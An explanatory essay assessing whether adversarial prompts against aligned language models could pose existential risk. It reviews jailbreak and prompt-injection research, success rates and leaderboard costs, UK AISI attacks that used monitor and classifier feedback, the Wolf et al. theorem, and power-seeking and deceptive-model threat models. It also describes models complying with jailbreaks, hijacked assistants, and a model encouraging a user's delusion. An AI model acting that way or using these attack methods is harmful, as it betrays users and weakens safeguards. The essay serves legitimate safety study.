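# Are adversarial prompts against aligned AI models an existential risk?

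## The claim that one failure could be devastating

An adversarial prompt is an input designed to make an AI model do what its training or safeguards should prevent. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decline harmful requests. Users and researchers keep finding wordings, and sometimes images, that get harmful answers anyway. Some people who study AI consider this a security problem like many others in computing. Others think it could be far worse, because they expect humanity's survival to depend one day on very capable models behaving as their developers intend.

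Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) report in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that some alignment researchers believe sufficiently advanced language models should be aligned to prevent an existential risk to humanity. If this were true, they write, an attack that makes such a model misaligned "even once would be devastating". An aligned model here is one trained to act as its developers intend, which includes declining to cause harm. Calling a model aligned does not imply that this training works on every input.

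The sentence is a conditional, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its premise to other people, with four citations. They neither argue for the premise nor say how likely it is. In the next sentence they say that even if those advanced capabilities never arrive, present models already face practical security risks. They conclude that current alignment techniques, which don't specifically account for inputs optimised by an adversary, are unlikely to eliminate the risks. Their experiments involved much smaller harms than the conditional describes. They counted an attack as successful if the model's output contained a word from a list of toxic words, and they describe the harms they produced as "fairly benign". Fear of extinction was still part of the motive for at least one of them. In the slides of his talk *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini answered the question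 "Why do we care?" with the public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, but this adds no argument for the premise.

One can dispute the premise that humanity needs advanced models to be aligned, but even if it is true, it does not follow that one lapse would be devastating. A city needs clean water to avoid an epidemic, but that does not mean one contaminated glass would start one. Anyone who claims that one lapse would be devastating must also show that a single lapse, in a single copy of a model, can do what a general failure of alignment would do.

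### The four works behind the premise

Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) is the oldest of the four citations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) lists it among writings that argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) will be very hard to align and could threaten civilisation. The paper also cites the book for the point that even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off.

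Their own paper applies the argument to modern training methods. Carlini and colleagues cite its 2022 version, which lists only Ngo as author. Training on human approval rewards a model for appearing harmless. A model that knows enough about its own situation might learn goals its developers did not intend, behave well while people are checking, and seek power after its release.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks a similar case into six premises and multiplies his rough confidence in each. He estimated about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 and raised this to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. These estimates cover power-seeking by misaligned systems in general, so they do not measure the risk from adversarial prompts specifically.

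The remaining citation fits the premise poorly because the premise concerns "sufficiently advanced" models. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that existing and near-term AI can make catastrophe from other sources, such as nuclear war and pandemics, more likely, and that this doesn't require very advanced AI.

Adversarial prompts are at most marginal to these arguments. Russell's book came out three years before ChatGPT. In the main text of their paper, Ngo and colleagues present adversarial examples as a remedy, since developers could search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen come closest in a passage on cybersecurity, but the attackers they describe tamper with the data a system learns from, rather than prompting it once it is trained. Carlsmith frames two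 of his premises in terms of the inputs a system meets in use, but the failures on those inputs come from problems with the system's own objectives, and no premise requires an attacker.

This affects how much the citations can support, because Ngo and Carlsmith worry about a model that has learned the wrong objectives and is dangerous without any outsider's involvement. The conditional claim by Carlini and colleagues extends that worry to a model that behaves well until an outsider makes it misbehave, and assumes the consequences would be as bad.

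### How a model learns to refuse, and how people get round it

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. During this stage, called pre-training, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. The resulting model imitates what people write on the internet, including abuse and dangerous know-how, and does not reliably follow instructions.

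Developers then train the model further. In instruction tuning, they use examples of tasks phrased as instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers. Developers train a scoring function to predict those judgements, then train the model to give high-scoring answers more often. If the judges rate a polite refusal above instructions for building a bomb, this training makes the refusal more likely.

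This training makes some answers more likely than others, but it doesn't give the model a rule it cannot break. Developers also train the model to be helpful, which can conflict with refusing harmful requests. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that many attacks exploit this conflict. A harmful request framed as a story or role-play draws on the model's tendency to do what the user asks, and it looks unlike the requests that developers used to train refusals.

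An adversarial prompt is usually called a jailbreak when the person talking to the model uses it. In an early example that Carlini and colleagues recount, users told ChatGPT that they were studying the harms of language models and asked it to help write test cases of what a model should not say. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks an honest user by planting adversarial text in material that the model reads for them. For example, an attacker could email instructions to someone whose assistant reads and writes their email, and the assistant could follow them and send the user's correspondence to the attacker. Unlike a jailbreak, an injected instruction may have to be hidden from the user, who would object to it. The literature uses these terms loosely (Millière calls both prompt injection), so it helps to check who is attacking whom in each study.

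### Existential and catastrophic risk

Carlini and colleagues cite a 2013 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the term "existential risk". Bostrom had introduced the topic in 2002, defining an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen). This would cover extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

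The word "permanently" distinguishes existential risks from catastrophic ones, which involve very large harm from which humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be one of the worst events in history, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. The word "devastating" in the conditional could describe either kind of risk, but only the existential kind matches the premise.

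Carlsmith's premises show how far a devastating failure can be from an existential one. One premise is that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways that do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Someone could accept that and still reject the next premise, that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. They could also reject the further premise that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats as a separate claim.

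### What has to be true for one prompt to be enough

For a single adversarial prompt to lead to an existential catastrophe, all of the following have to hold:

1. Someone finds an input that works on the model in question. That such an input exists among all possible inputs is not sufficient. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, automated attacks on text often missed inputs that the researchers already knew to exist.
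2. The input changes the model's conduct in a dangerous way. An insult breaks the developer's rules and endangers nobody. Forbidden advice can also be bad advice, as it was when one of the small models in the same study explained how to get away with murder.
3. The harm outlasts the conversation or spreads beyond it. A prompt does not normally alter a model's parameters, so the next conversation starts from the same state as before. Something has to carry the effect out: a person who acts on the answer, a tool that the model operates, a stored file, or another model that reads the output.
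4. Nothing outside the model stops it. The developer may run a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous, and may close the attacker's account. Beyond the developer there are laboratories that refuse orders, network administrators, police and public health services. When the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the parameters and anyone can run it, the developer's outside safeguards drop away but the rest of the world's do not.
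5. The model is capable enough for the harm to be irrecoverable.

Read literally, "even once" means that whenever someone finds a prompt that works against a sufficiently advanced model, the other four conditions follow. That is a very strong claim, and a single harmless jailbreak of such a model would refute it. A weaker reading, which seems to us a more plausible worry, is that any one successful attack will probably not end in catastrophe, but there will be a great many of them. Suppose that each successful attack independently has a chance *p* of ending in catastrophe. The chance that at least one of *n* attacks does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million and there are a million successful attacks, this is about 63 per cent.

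That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Wording, equipment and luck can vary between attempts, but the model's capability is the same in all of them. If the model cannot help cause irrecoverable harm, *p* is zero and more attempts add no risk. For the same reason, a long record of harmless jailbreaks is good evidence about the models in the record but much weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

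In 2023, Millière held that adversarial prompts showed the alignment problem to be unsolved, but that the best language models of the day raised no immediate concern about catastrophic or existential risk. The attacks worked, but the models lacked the capability to cause harm on that scale. He added that the same failure might have catastrophic consequences in future models that could discover new knowledge in a field such as viral pathogenesis, the study of how viruses cause disease. His reassurance applied to GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so the risk has to be reassessed for each new generation.

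### Harm through a person and harm through the model

The conditions for a devastating failure look quite different depending on who or what does the damage. Millière borrows a distinction from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini between a "malicious actor catastrophe", which results from deliberate misuse, and a "misalignment catastrophe", in which people lose control of an AI system. An adversarial prompt could in principle contribute to either.

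In the misuse scenario, a person uses the subverted model to cause harm. The model needs no aims of its own, and it can go back to refusing a minute later because the attacker already has the answer. The danger depends on the capability gain, meaning what the jailbreak lets the attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. Carlini and colleagues note that the open models they attacked were built on unaligned base models that anyone could download, so a person with bad intentions could skip the attack. Even with a large capability gain, the attacker would still have practical work to do, such as getting hold of materials and avoiding arrest. An attack that killed very many people could also still leave humanity able to recover.

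In the loss-of-control route, an adversarial prompt subverts the model, which then acts against people and cannot be stopped. This route requires far more of the model. It has to continue on its harmful course without the attacker's guidance, have access to tools or systems through which to act, and defeat the people who try to shut it down. If it could do all that, it would be easier to explain why the harm would be permanent. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread, with a capable power-seeking system that would work against every attempt to contain it.

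Evidence about one route is therefore weak evidence about the other. An experiment in which a jailbroken model gives a correct laboratory protocol is evidence about misuse, but it doesn't show whether the model would pursue any goal after the conversation ended. The type of attack doesn't determine the route either. When an injected instruction makes an email assistant send its user's correspondence to a thief, the model acts, but this is misuse because a person chose the goal and benefits from the result. It would become a loss of control if the assistant continued after the thief, the user and the developer had all tried and failed to stop it.

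## How often adversarial prompts succeed

How hard it is to find an adversarial prompt that works depends on the attacker's methods as well as on the model, so success rates are easy to misread. In 2023, for example, Carlini and colleagues found that their attacks through text mostly failed, while their attacks through images succeeded every time.

### The failed searches of 2023

The text attacks used two existing programs, ARCA and GBDA, which search automatically for an input that makes a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. Each program could change up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). Against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic output, ARCA succeeded in 6 to 8 per cent of cases and GBDA in at most about 1 per cent. These low rates could mean that Vicuna's training had made it robust, or just that the programs were bad at searching.

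To find out which, the researchers tested the programs on problems that were guaranteed to have a solution. They used brute force to find an input that made GPT-2, an older model that is easier to attack, produce a very rare continuation, with a probability of about one in a million. They then had both programs search the same set of possible inputs. ARCA found a working input in 11.1 per cent of cases and GBDA in 3.1 per cent. Letting the programs alter ten times as much text raised these rates only to 30.6 and 9.5 per cent.

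ARCA's failures on Vicuna were very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust, because a search that misses almost nine out of ten inputs known to exist will probably miss many that nobody knows about. In later tests too, a failed search shows only that a particular method found nothing within its budget, although one working prompt is enough to prove that a model is vulnerable. A failed search is better evidence of robustness if the same method usually finds vulnerabilities where they exist.

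Image attacks had a 100 per cent success rate on all the models tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, which are all open models that accept both pictures and text. Searching for attacks is much easier with images than with text because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. The researchers also had complete access to the models' parameters, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

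From these two results they conjectured that a better search through text might also get harmful output from an aligned model. The conjecture has held up. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which Carlini and Nasr wrote with others, presented a stronger automated search. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) class it with methods that can be particularly effective against the most robust models but take far more resources than trying ready-made prompts.

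Developers now search their own products for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard graphics processor to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each. The best one at first let an attacker complete 10.0 per cent of a set of hacking tasks despite all the safeguards. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, the same jailbreak let an attacker complete 0 per cent, but OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model.

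### A theorem about prompts that must exist

One can also argue that working prompts exist without searching for any. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem to this effect. They assume that every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for a given behaviour, such as politeness or harmlessness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it produces. They then write the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of two parts:

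P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone has typed a prompt. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, however small it may be.
- The average score of P₋ is no higher than some negative number γ.
- P₋ stays distinguishable from P₊. However long a text drawn from P₋ already is, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the next sentence's probability under P₋ and its probability under P₊ exceeds a positive constant β.

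Under these assumptions, for any positive number ε, some prompt lowers the model's expected score below γ + ε. So some prompt makes the model behave about as badly as its ill-behaved component, even if its score without a prompt is close to +1.

This happens because a prompt changes the weights of the two components. A language model continues the text it is given, so text typical of P₋, the ill-behaved component, is evidence that the continuation should also come from P₋. After *n* such sentences, the log-odds in favour of P₋ have risen by more than *n*β on average. They started at about −ln(1/α), so the two components become equally likely after about ln(1/α)/β sentences or sooner. If α were one in a billion and β were 1, that would be about 21 sentences. Making P₋ a billion times rarer still would only double the number. Wolf and colleagues therefore conclude that training which makes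 a behaviour rare, without removing it altogether, is not safe against adversarial prompts.

The assumption about β requires more than a nonzero chance of misbehaving. A model that produces a harmful sentence at random once in a billion replies, and then carries on normally, has no persistent ill-behaved component for a prompt to bring out, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But Wolf and colleagues offer evidence that real models have something like the structure they assume. In experiments on the LLaMA family of open models, they estimated values of β and used the construction from their proof to produce prompts that worked.

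None of this gives a success rate for a deployed system. The theorem assumes a model with fixed parameters and a prompt as long as needed, whereas a commercial service limits input length and may screen inputs with a safety classifier. A long text typical of bad behaviour could be easy for such a classifier to detect. Wolf and colleagues extend the result to one simple defence, in which the system generates several answers and returns the best-behaved one, but the theorem does not bound how long an attacker would need against a full set of safeguards. It also does not measure harm, since a score of −1 for politeness means only that the model is very rude.

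### Small chances and many attempts

Suppose training and safeguards have made success very rare. If attempts are independent and *p* is now the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds.

If *p* is one in a billion (10⁻⁹), the chance of at least one success in a billion attempts is again about 63 per cent. When the total risk is small, it is roughly *n* times *p*, so keeping it at 1 per cent over a billion attempts requires *p* to be about 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion. Ordinary testing cannot establish a figure that low, because a tester would need about 300 billion independent attempts without a single success to be 95 per cent confident that *p* is no higher than 10⁻¹¹.

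In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the gap between evaluation sets, which typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, and deployed models, which process billions a day. Most of those queries are innocent, so a billion attacks would take much longer than a day, but a developer still has to estimate from a very small sample how a model will respond to a very large number of attacks.

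They drop the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that usually gets a refusal can occasionally get a harmful answer. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. If query *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ*, and the model answers each of *n* queries once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

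A few unusual queries can account for nearly all of the risk. Suppose that one query in 10,000 gets a harmful answer a tenth of the time and that the others never do. A test with 1,000 queries has about a 90 per cent chance of including none of the dangerous ones, in which case it would find no harmful answers. Over 100,000 queries from the same source, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent.

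Jones and colleagues use a small test to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce a harmful answer. They estimate this probability for each query in the test, including queries that have never yet produced a harmful answer, and take the ten highest values. After a suitable transformation, the highest values tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers extend the line to the size of the larger set.

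The researchers tested this forecasting method on two Claude models from 2024 and their two base models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give a developer false confidence.

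This is useful progress on one part of the problem, but the largest sets in these tests were still about 10,000 times smaller than a billion queries. The method also assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the misuse experiments assume attackers who do not adapt. Real attackers do adapt, so their attempts are not independent, which also undermines the simple formula.

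The model's flaws, like its capability, are the same in every attempt. In an extreme case, the average chance of success per attempt is one in a billion only because there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the model has a flaw that lets every attempt succeed. The chance of at least one success in a billion attempts is then one in a billion, instead of the 63 per cent it would be if the attempts were independent. If the flaw exists, all billion attempts succeed. For a given average chance per attempt, shared flaws make at least one success less likely than independent attempts would, and make a large number of successes more likely.

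Attackers can also learn from a refusal and change the next attempt, so their chance of success may rise as they go on. Once somebody publishes a method that works, other people can copy it and succeed at a very high rate until the developer fixes the weakness, after which the rate may drop almost to zero. No single value of *p* describes these changes. For a determined attacker, a more informative measure is how much effort it takes to find the first method that works reliably, and the best comparison of current models reports something close to this.

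### Four leading models in July 2026

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks the safeguards of leading models. For its tests, Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random to make 1,000 attacks, and one experienced tester specified another 500 by hand. They ran all 1,500 against each model through the ordinary paid interface, with whatever safeguards the developer had in place.

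FAR.AI tested the attacks using a set of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technically specific questions that human experts had reviewed, and half were more general questions with an obviously harmful purpose. To save money, FAR.AI tested in three stages. An attack first had to succeed on half of eight requests in an area, then on half of another 24. FAR.AI tested the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the area, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of them in at least one area.

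| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

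The difference between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance. More than three quarters of the expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and nearly half were on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester had not tuned the attacks to any particular model. The tester also found no universal jailbreak for two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The dollar figures are estimates for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools and combines the building blocks at random. Timm and colleagues regard them as a relative measure of difficulty for anybody else. For Grok 4.5, the technical report's $58 buys a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and the estimate falls to $24 in the cyber area alone. The report doesn't support the stronger claim on FAR.AI's launch page, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough for an attack that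 extracted harmful information in every area tested. In biology, the area most relevant to a pandemic, the expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5.

Automated graders classified each answer as a success or a failure. Timm and colleagues compared the graders' results with human judgements on 600 examples. After rechecking the disagreements, they found that the graders had wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones. The true counts for the two weaker models may therefore be higher. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct or would have helped a real attacker.

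The lack of successful attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is much better evidence of robustness than ARCA's failures on Vicuna, since the same set of attacks broke two other leading models hundreds of times. It doesn't prove that no jailbreak exists, because by the usual statistical rule, no successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The attacks' building blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so a 0.3 per cent rate would mean roughly 300,000 working jailbreaks.

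The tests were also limited to fixed attacks, which an attacker prepares in advance and does not change in response to the model's answers. FAR.AI deferred attacks that adapt to their target because they cost too much to run at this scale, although they can work where fixed attacks no longer do. It did not test models working as agents, which carry out long tasks by operating tools.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 Sol

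The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 and found universal jailbreaks in the cyber area in every round. OpenAI reported this in its system card of 9 July 2026, less than a week before FAR.AI tested the same model and found none. AISI's blog index lists no separate post about the institute's tests, so the details come from OpenAI, whose model was being tested. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate them, because they reflect badly on its safeguards.

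According to OpenAI, AISI often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak. Some of these jailbreaks let the model work through long tasks as an agent, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks that AISI reported and worked to block them before the launch. AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information over many exchanges with the model. He contrasts this with getting a model to say something toxic once, which is closer to what Carlini and colleagues measured. The system card doesn't give the percentage of requests that one of AISI's jailbreaks had to unlock, so readers can't compare AISI's standard directly with FAR.AI's threshold of 75 per cent.

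AISI's results and FAR.AI's result of zero are compatible because the two organisations attacked in different ways. FAR.AI sent 1,500 prepared attacks and recorded the responses. AISI's testers could revise an attack as they went, and they had access that outsiders don't get. They could read the reasoning of the system that monitors the model, they knew the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and they saw immediately how the safety classifiers had labelled each attempt. The timing may matter too, since FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had dealt with the jailbreaks AISI had reported.

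The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but the technology news site The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

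AISI's privileged access explains some of its success, but probably not all of it. In February 2026 it announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues, who list it among the methods they excluded, describe it as working without access to the model's internals. An attacker with enough skill and money might therefore succeed without the help AISI had from OpenAI.

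Working adversarial prompts probably exist for the best-defended models of 2026, and a well-equipped team can probably find some of them, at least for cyber requests. We can't infer a success rate for ordinary attackers from this, because they have less information, may lose their accounts while they experiment, and have to start again when the developer closes a gap. Neither FAR.AI nor AISI measured how often such attackers succeed. An attacker who doesn't need the strongest model can also choose a weaker target. In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak for at least one leading model cost less than a restaurant meal for two, given the right tools.

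## What a successful prompt changes in the model

An adversarial prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so it isn't obvious in what sense the model "becomes misaligned". The parameters determine how likely each possible answer is for any given input, so the prompt was just as likely to produce the harmful answer before the attacker typed it. The attack exposes a fault the model already had and changes only the state of one conversation.

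That state can persist after the attacker's message, because a model generates each word from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier words. Carlini and colleagues therefore searched only for inputs that made a model begin its answer with a harmful phrase, and found that it then continued to produce harmful text without further manipulation.

People call a jailbroken model misaligned in three different cases. The simplest is compliance, where the model does what a malicious user asks. In a harmless example from *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) set up models to refuse mathematics questions, then used jailbreaks to get them to answer.

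A successful prompt injection hijacks the model, so that it follows a third party's instructions instead of its user's. For example, a web page about baking bread could contain hidden text telling AI models to reply in rhyme, so that a user who asks for a summary gets a poem. The goal again comes from a person, though not the one the model is supposed to be working for.

The last possibility is that the prompt changes the model's character, and the model starts to pursue harmful ends that nobody specified. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild case. The researchers showed a model examples of reckless advice on one narrow subject, then asked about feeling isolated after a move abroad, without requesting bad advice. The model recommended cutting off one's existing social support and adapting by "sink-or-swim".

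Carlsmith and Ngo and colleagues worry about a misaligned agent with goals of its own, and a model resembles such an agent only if the prompt changes its character. The experiments by Carlini and colleagues measured only compliance, because a model that swears on demand has done what the attacker wanted, and their check for toxic words could not detect any further goal. Their warning about a model that becomes misaligned "even once" is much more plausible for a change of character, which they did not test.

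### Do jailbreaks show what a model values?

A model that complies with a jailbreak may never have held the value its refusals seemed to express. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an online forum post, argues for this reading. Inner misalignment means training rewarded the right behaviour, but the model learned a different objective that produced that behaviour during training.

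The argument considers only flagrant requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. Nobody who rated answers during training approved of such requests, so the training signal was correct. The model has also processed enough text to predict that people would condemn them, and developers have strong commercial reasons to stop jailbreaks. Yet people have bypassed refusals by translating a request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense or wrapping it in a data file. A person who cared about not helping others cause harm would still refuse if the tense changed. The post concludes that models learned narrow cues that accompanied harmful requests in training, rather than the rule against helping with harm. It presents this as evidence against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will easily learn human values because their training text is full of them.

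This could be called merely a failure of adversarial robustness, which says little about goals, but according to a footnote to the post, that description does not fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway. Commenters defend the description in other ways. One cites a well-known jailbreak in which a user asks the model to play their late grandmother, who used to recite the recipe for napalm at bedtime. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe and repeating it would do no harm. On this view, the model's moral judgement was reasonable, and its mistake was to believe the story. The commenter adds that an appeal to unusual moral circumstances can only work on a model that has absorbed some moral system.

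The same commenter also argues that a language model simulates many characters and that only the characters can have values. A prompt telling the model to be "DAN", who can Do Anything Now, replaces the helpful assistant with another character, so the assistant's values may be intact even though it is no longer answering. The post's author replies that the safety of the model as a whole is what matters, and that a well-behaved character offers little protection if an attacker can easily replace it.

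The deception argument applies to the grandmother story but not to requests in Zulu or the apparent gibberish that automated searches find, because neither gives the model a false belief that would justify its answer. However, a model that recognises a harmful request in plain English may not recognise it in every other form, so "it knows the rule" is harder to establish than the post suggests. A model with shallow values and a model with sound values but unreliable recognition would both fail to refuse some harmful requests in unusual forms. Telling them apart would take evidence about what happens inside the model.

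If the post is right that refusal only ever depended on a set of narrow cues, then the model lacks a restraint, which is different from having a conflicting goal. The agent in Carlsmith's argument seeks power to serve its goals, and a model that gives out recipes in Zulu has shown no sign of such goals. Jailbreaks are therefore fairly good evidence against the view that alignment comes easily, but weak evidence that a model has dangerous goals. Millière avoids the question by defining alignment in terms of behaviour alone, since he thinks current models plausibly lack the beliefs and desires that having values might require.

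### Learning bad behaviour from the prompt

Millière's explanation of why jailbreaks work starts from in-context learning. If a prompt contains a few English sentences with their French translations and then another English sentence, a language model will usually translate it, although nobody has adjusted its parameters for the task. Research on this ability, mostly with toy models, suggests that the network does something similar to training as it processes the prompt, building an internal objective from the examples and improving its predictions against it.

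A prompt may act as a temporary retraining that undoes the model's training to refuse. Millière cites a study in which retraining a model on only 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs made it break its rules in more than 99 per cent of later tests. In another study, a few harmful examples in the prompt were enough to get harmful answers to new requests. Many jailbreaks contain no examples, and for those he suggests more tentatively that describing a role may activate a character type the model learned in pre-training. He concludes that developers may be unable to remove the vulnerability without also damaging the ability to learn from a prompt, which is what makes the models useful. He also expects longer prompts to give attackers more opportunities.

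The internal objective in this account concerns the task in the prompt and disappears with it. It could explain why a model complies, but not how it would acquire a lasting goal.

Liu and colleagues tested whether examples in a prompt can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of those examples. Earlier work had found that retraining a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Liu and colleagues, Afonin and others then found the same effect from examples in the prompt alone. But those prompts both exposed the model to harmful text and invited it to continue in the same way.

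To separate the two, Liu and colleagues put sets of eight harmful answers, about either risky investments or extreme sports, into two versions of a prompt. One version presented the answers as examples of how the assistant responds, and the other presented them as documents to consult. The researchers then asked 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored at least 50 for coherence but below 30 for alignment. Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced an answer confirmed the main contrasts.

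Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers more often when it was given text as examples than when it was given the same text as documents. The difference was 30.0 percentage points for the financial text and 31.6 points for the sports text. With documents, the rate stayed below 1 per cent. The gap was about as large on a stricter set of 35 questions with no connection to money, physical danger, medicine or crime.

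When the financial answers appeared as documents, adding an explicit request to continue in the style of the preceding text raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 68.0 per cent. A request to continue safe advice produced no misaligned answers, so the effect needs both harmful content and an invitation to continue it. Two attacks that had worked in 40 to 56 per cent of cases never worked in 105 trials per condition when a system message (an instruction from whoever deploys the model) labelled the harmful text as untrusted evidence.

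These results support Millière's idea that a prompt can have some of the effects of retraining, but they count against the claim that this vulnerability is inseparable from learning in context. The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1 than in Gemini and weaker still in Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, although they can also learn from examples. In Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as the model began to refuse. Longer prompts may not reduce compliance with direct requests in the same way, since jailbreaks with 50 to 200 examples worked in tests by Nikolić and colleagues.

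It is also unclear whether Gemini's character changed. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction following would produce the same pattern, because a model that is invited to continue harmful behaviour and complies will produce more of it. They scored answers to separate questions, and the model had no opportunity to act.

### How the assistant character drifts

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the internal activity of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, as each played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. It then subtracted the average activity across these roles from the model's activity in its default role as a helpful assistant. The difference is a direction that the paper calls the Assistant Axis, and the model's position along it measures how closely the model is keeping to its default character.

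They then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The assistant character held fairly steady in conversations about coding and writing. It drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, even though no one attempted a jailbreak. In one case, a simulated user came to believe they were discovering a new kind of machine mind and mentioned that their family was worried, and Qwen encouraged the belief.

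Drifting from the default assistant character makes a model more likely to give harmful answers, but does not guarantee them. The further a model had drifted after one message, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the next message (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). The role the model takes on also matters. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often.

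The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Lu and colleagues infer that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position, although the message itself depends on the earlier conversation.

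One jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the model at first gave unethical advice consistently. The simulated user then asked several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's internal state moved back into the assistant's normal range. When the user next asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs. An agent with a harmful aim of its own would have a reason to resist being led back to good behaviour in this way.

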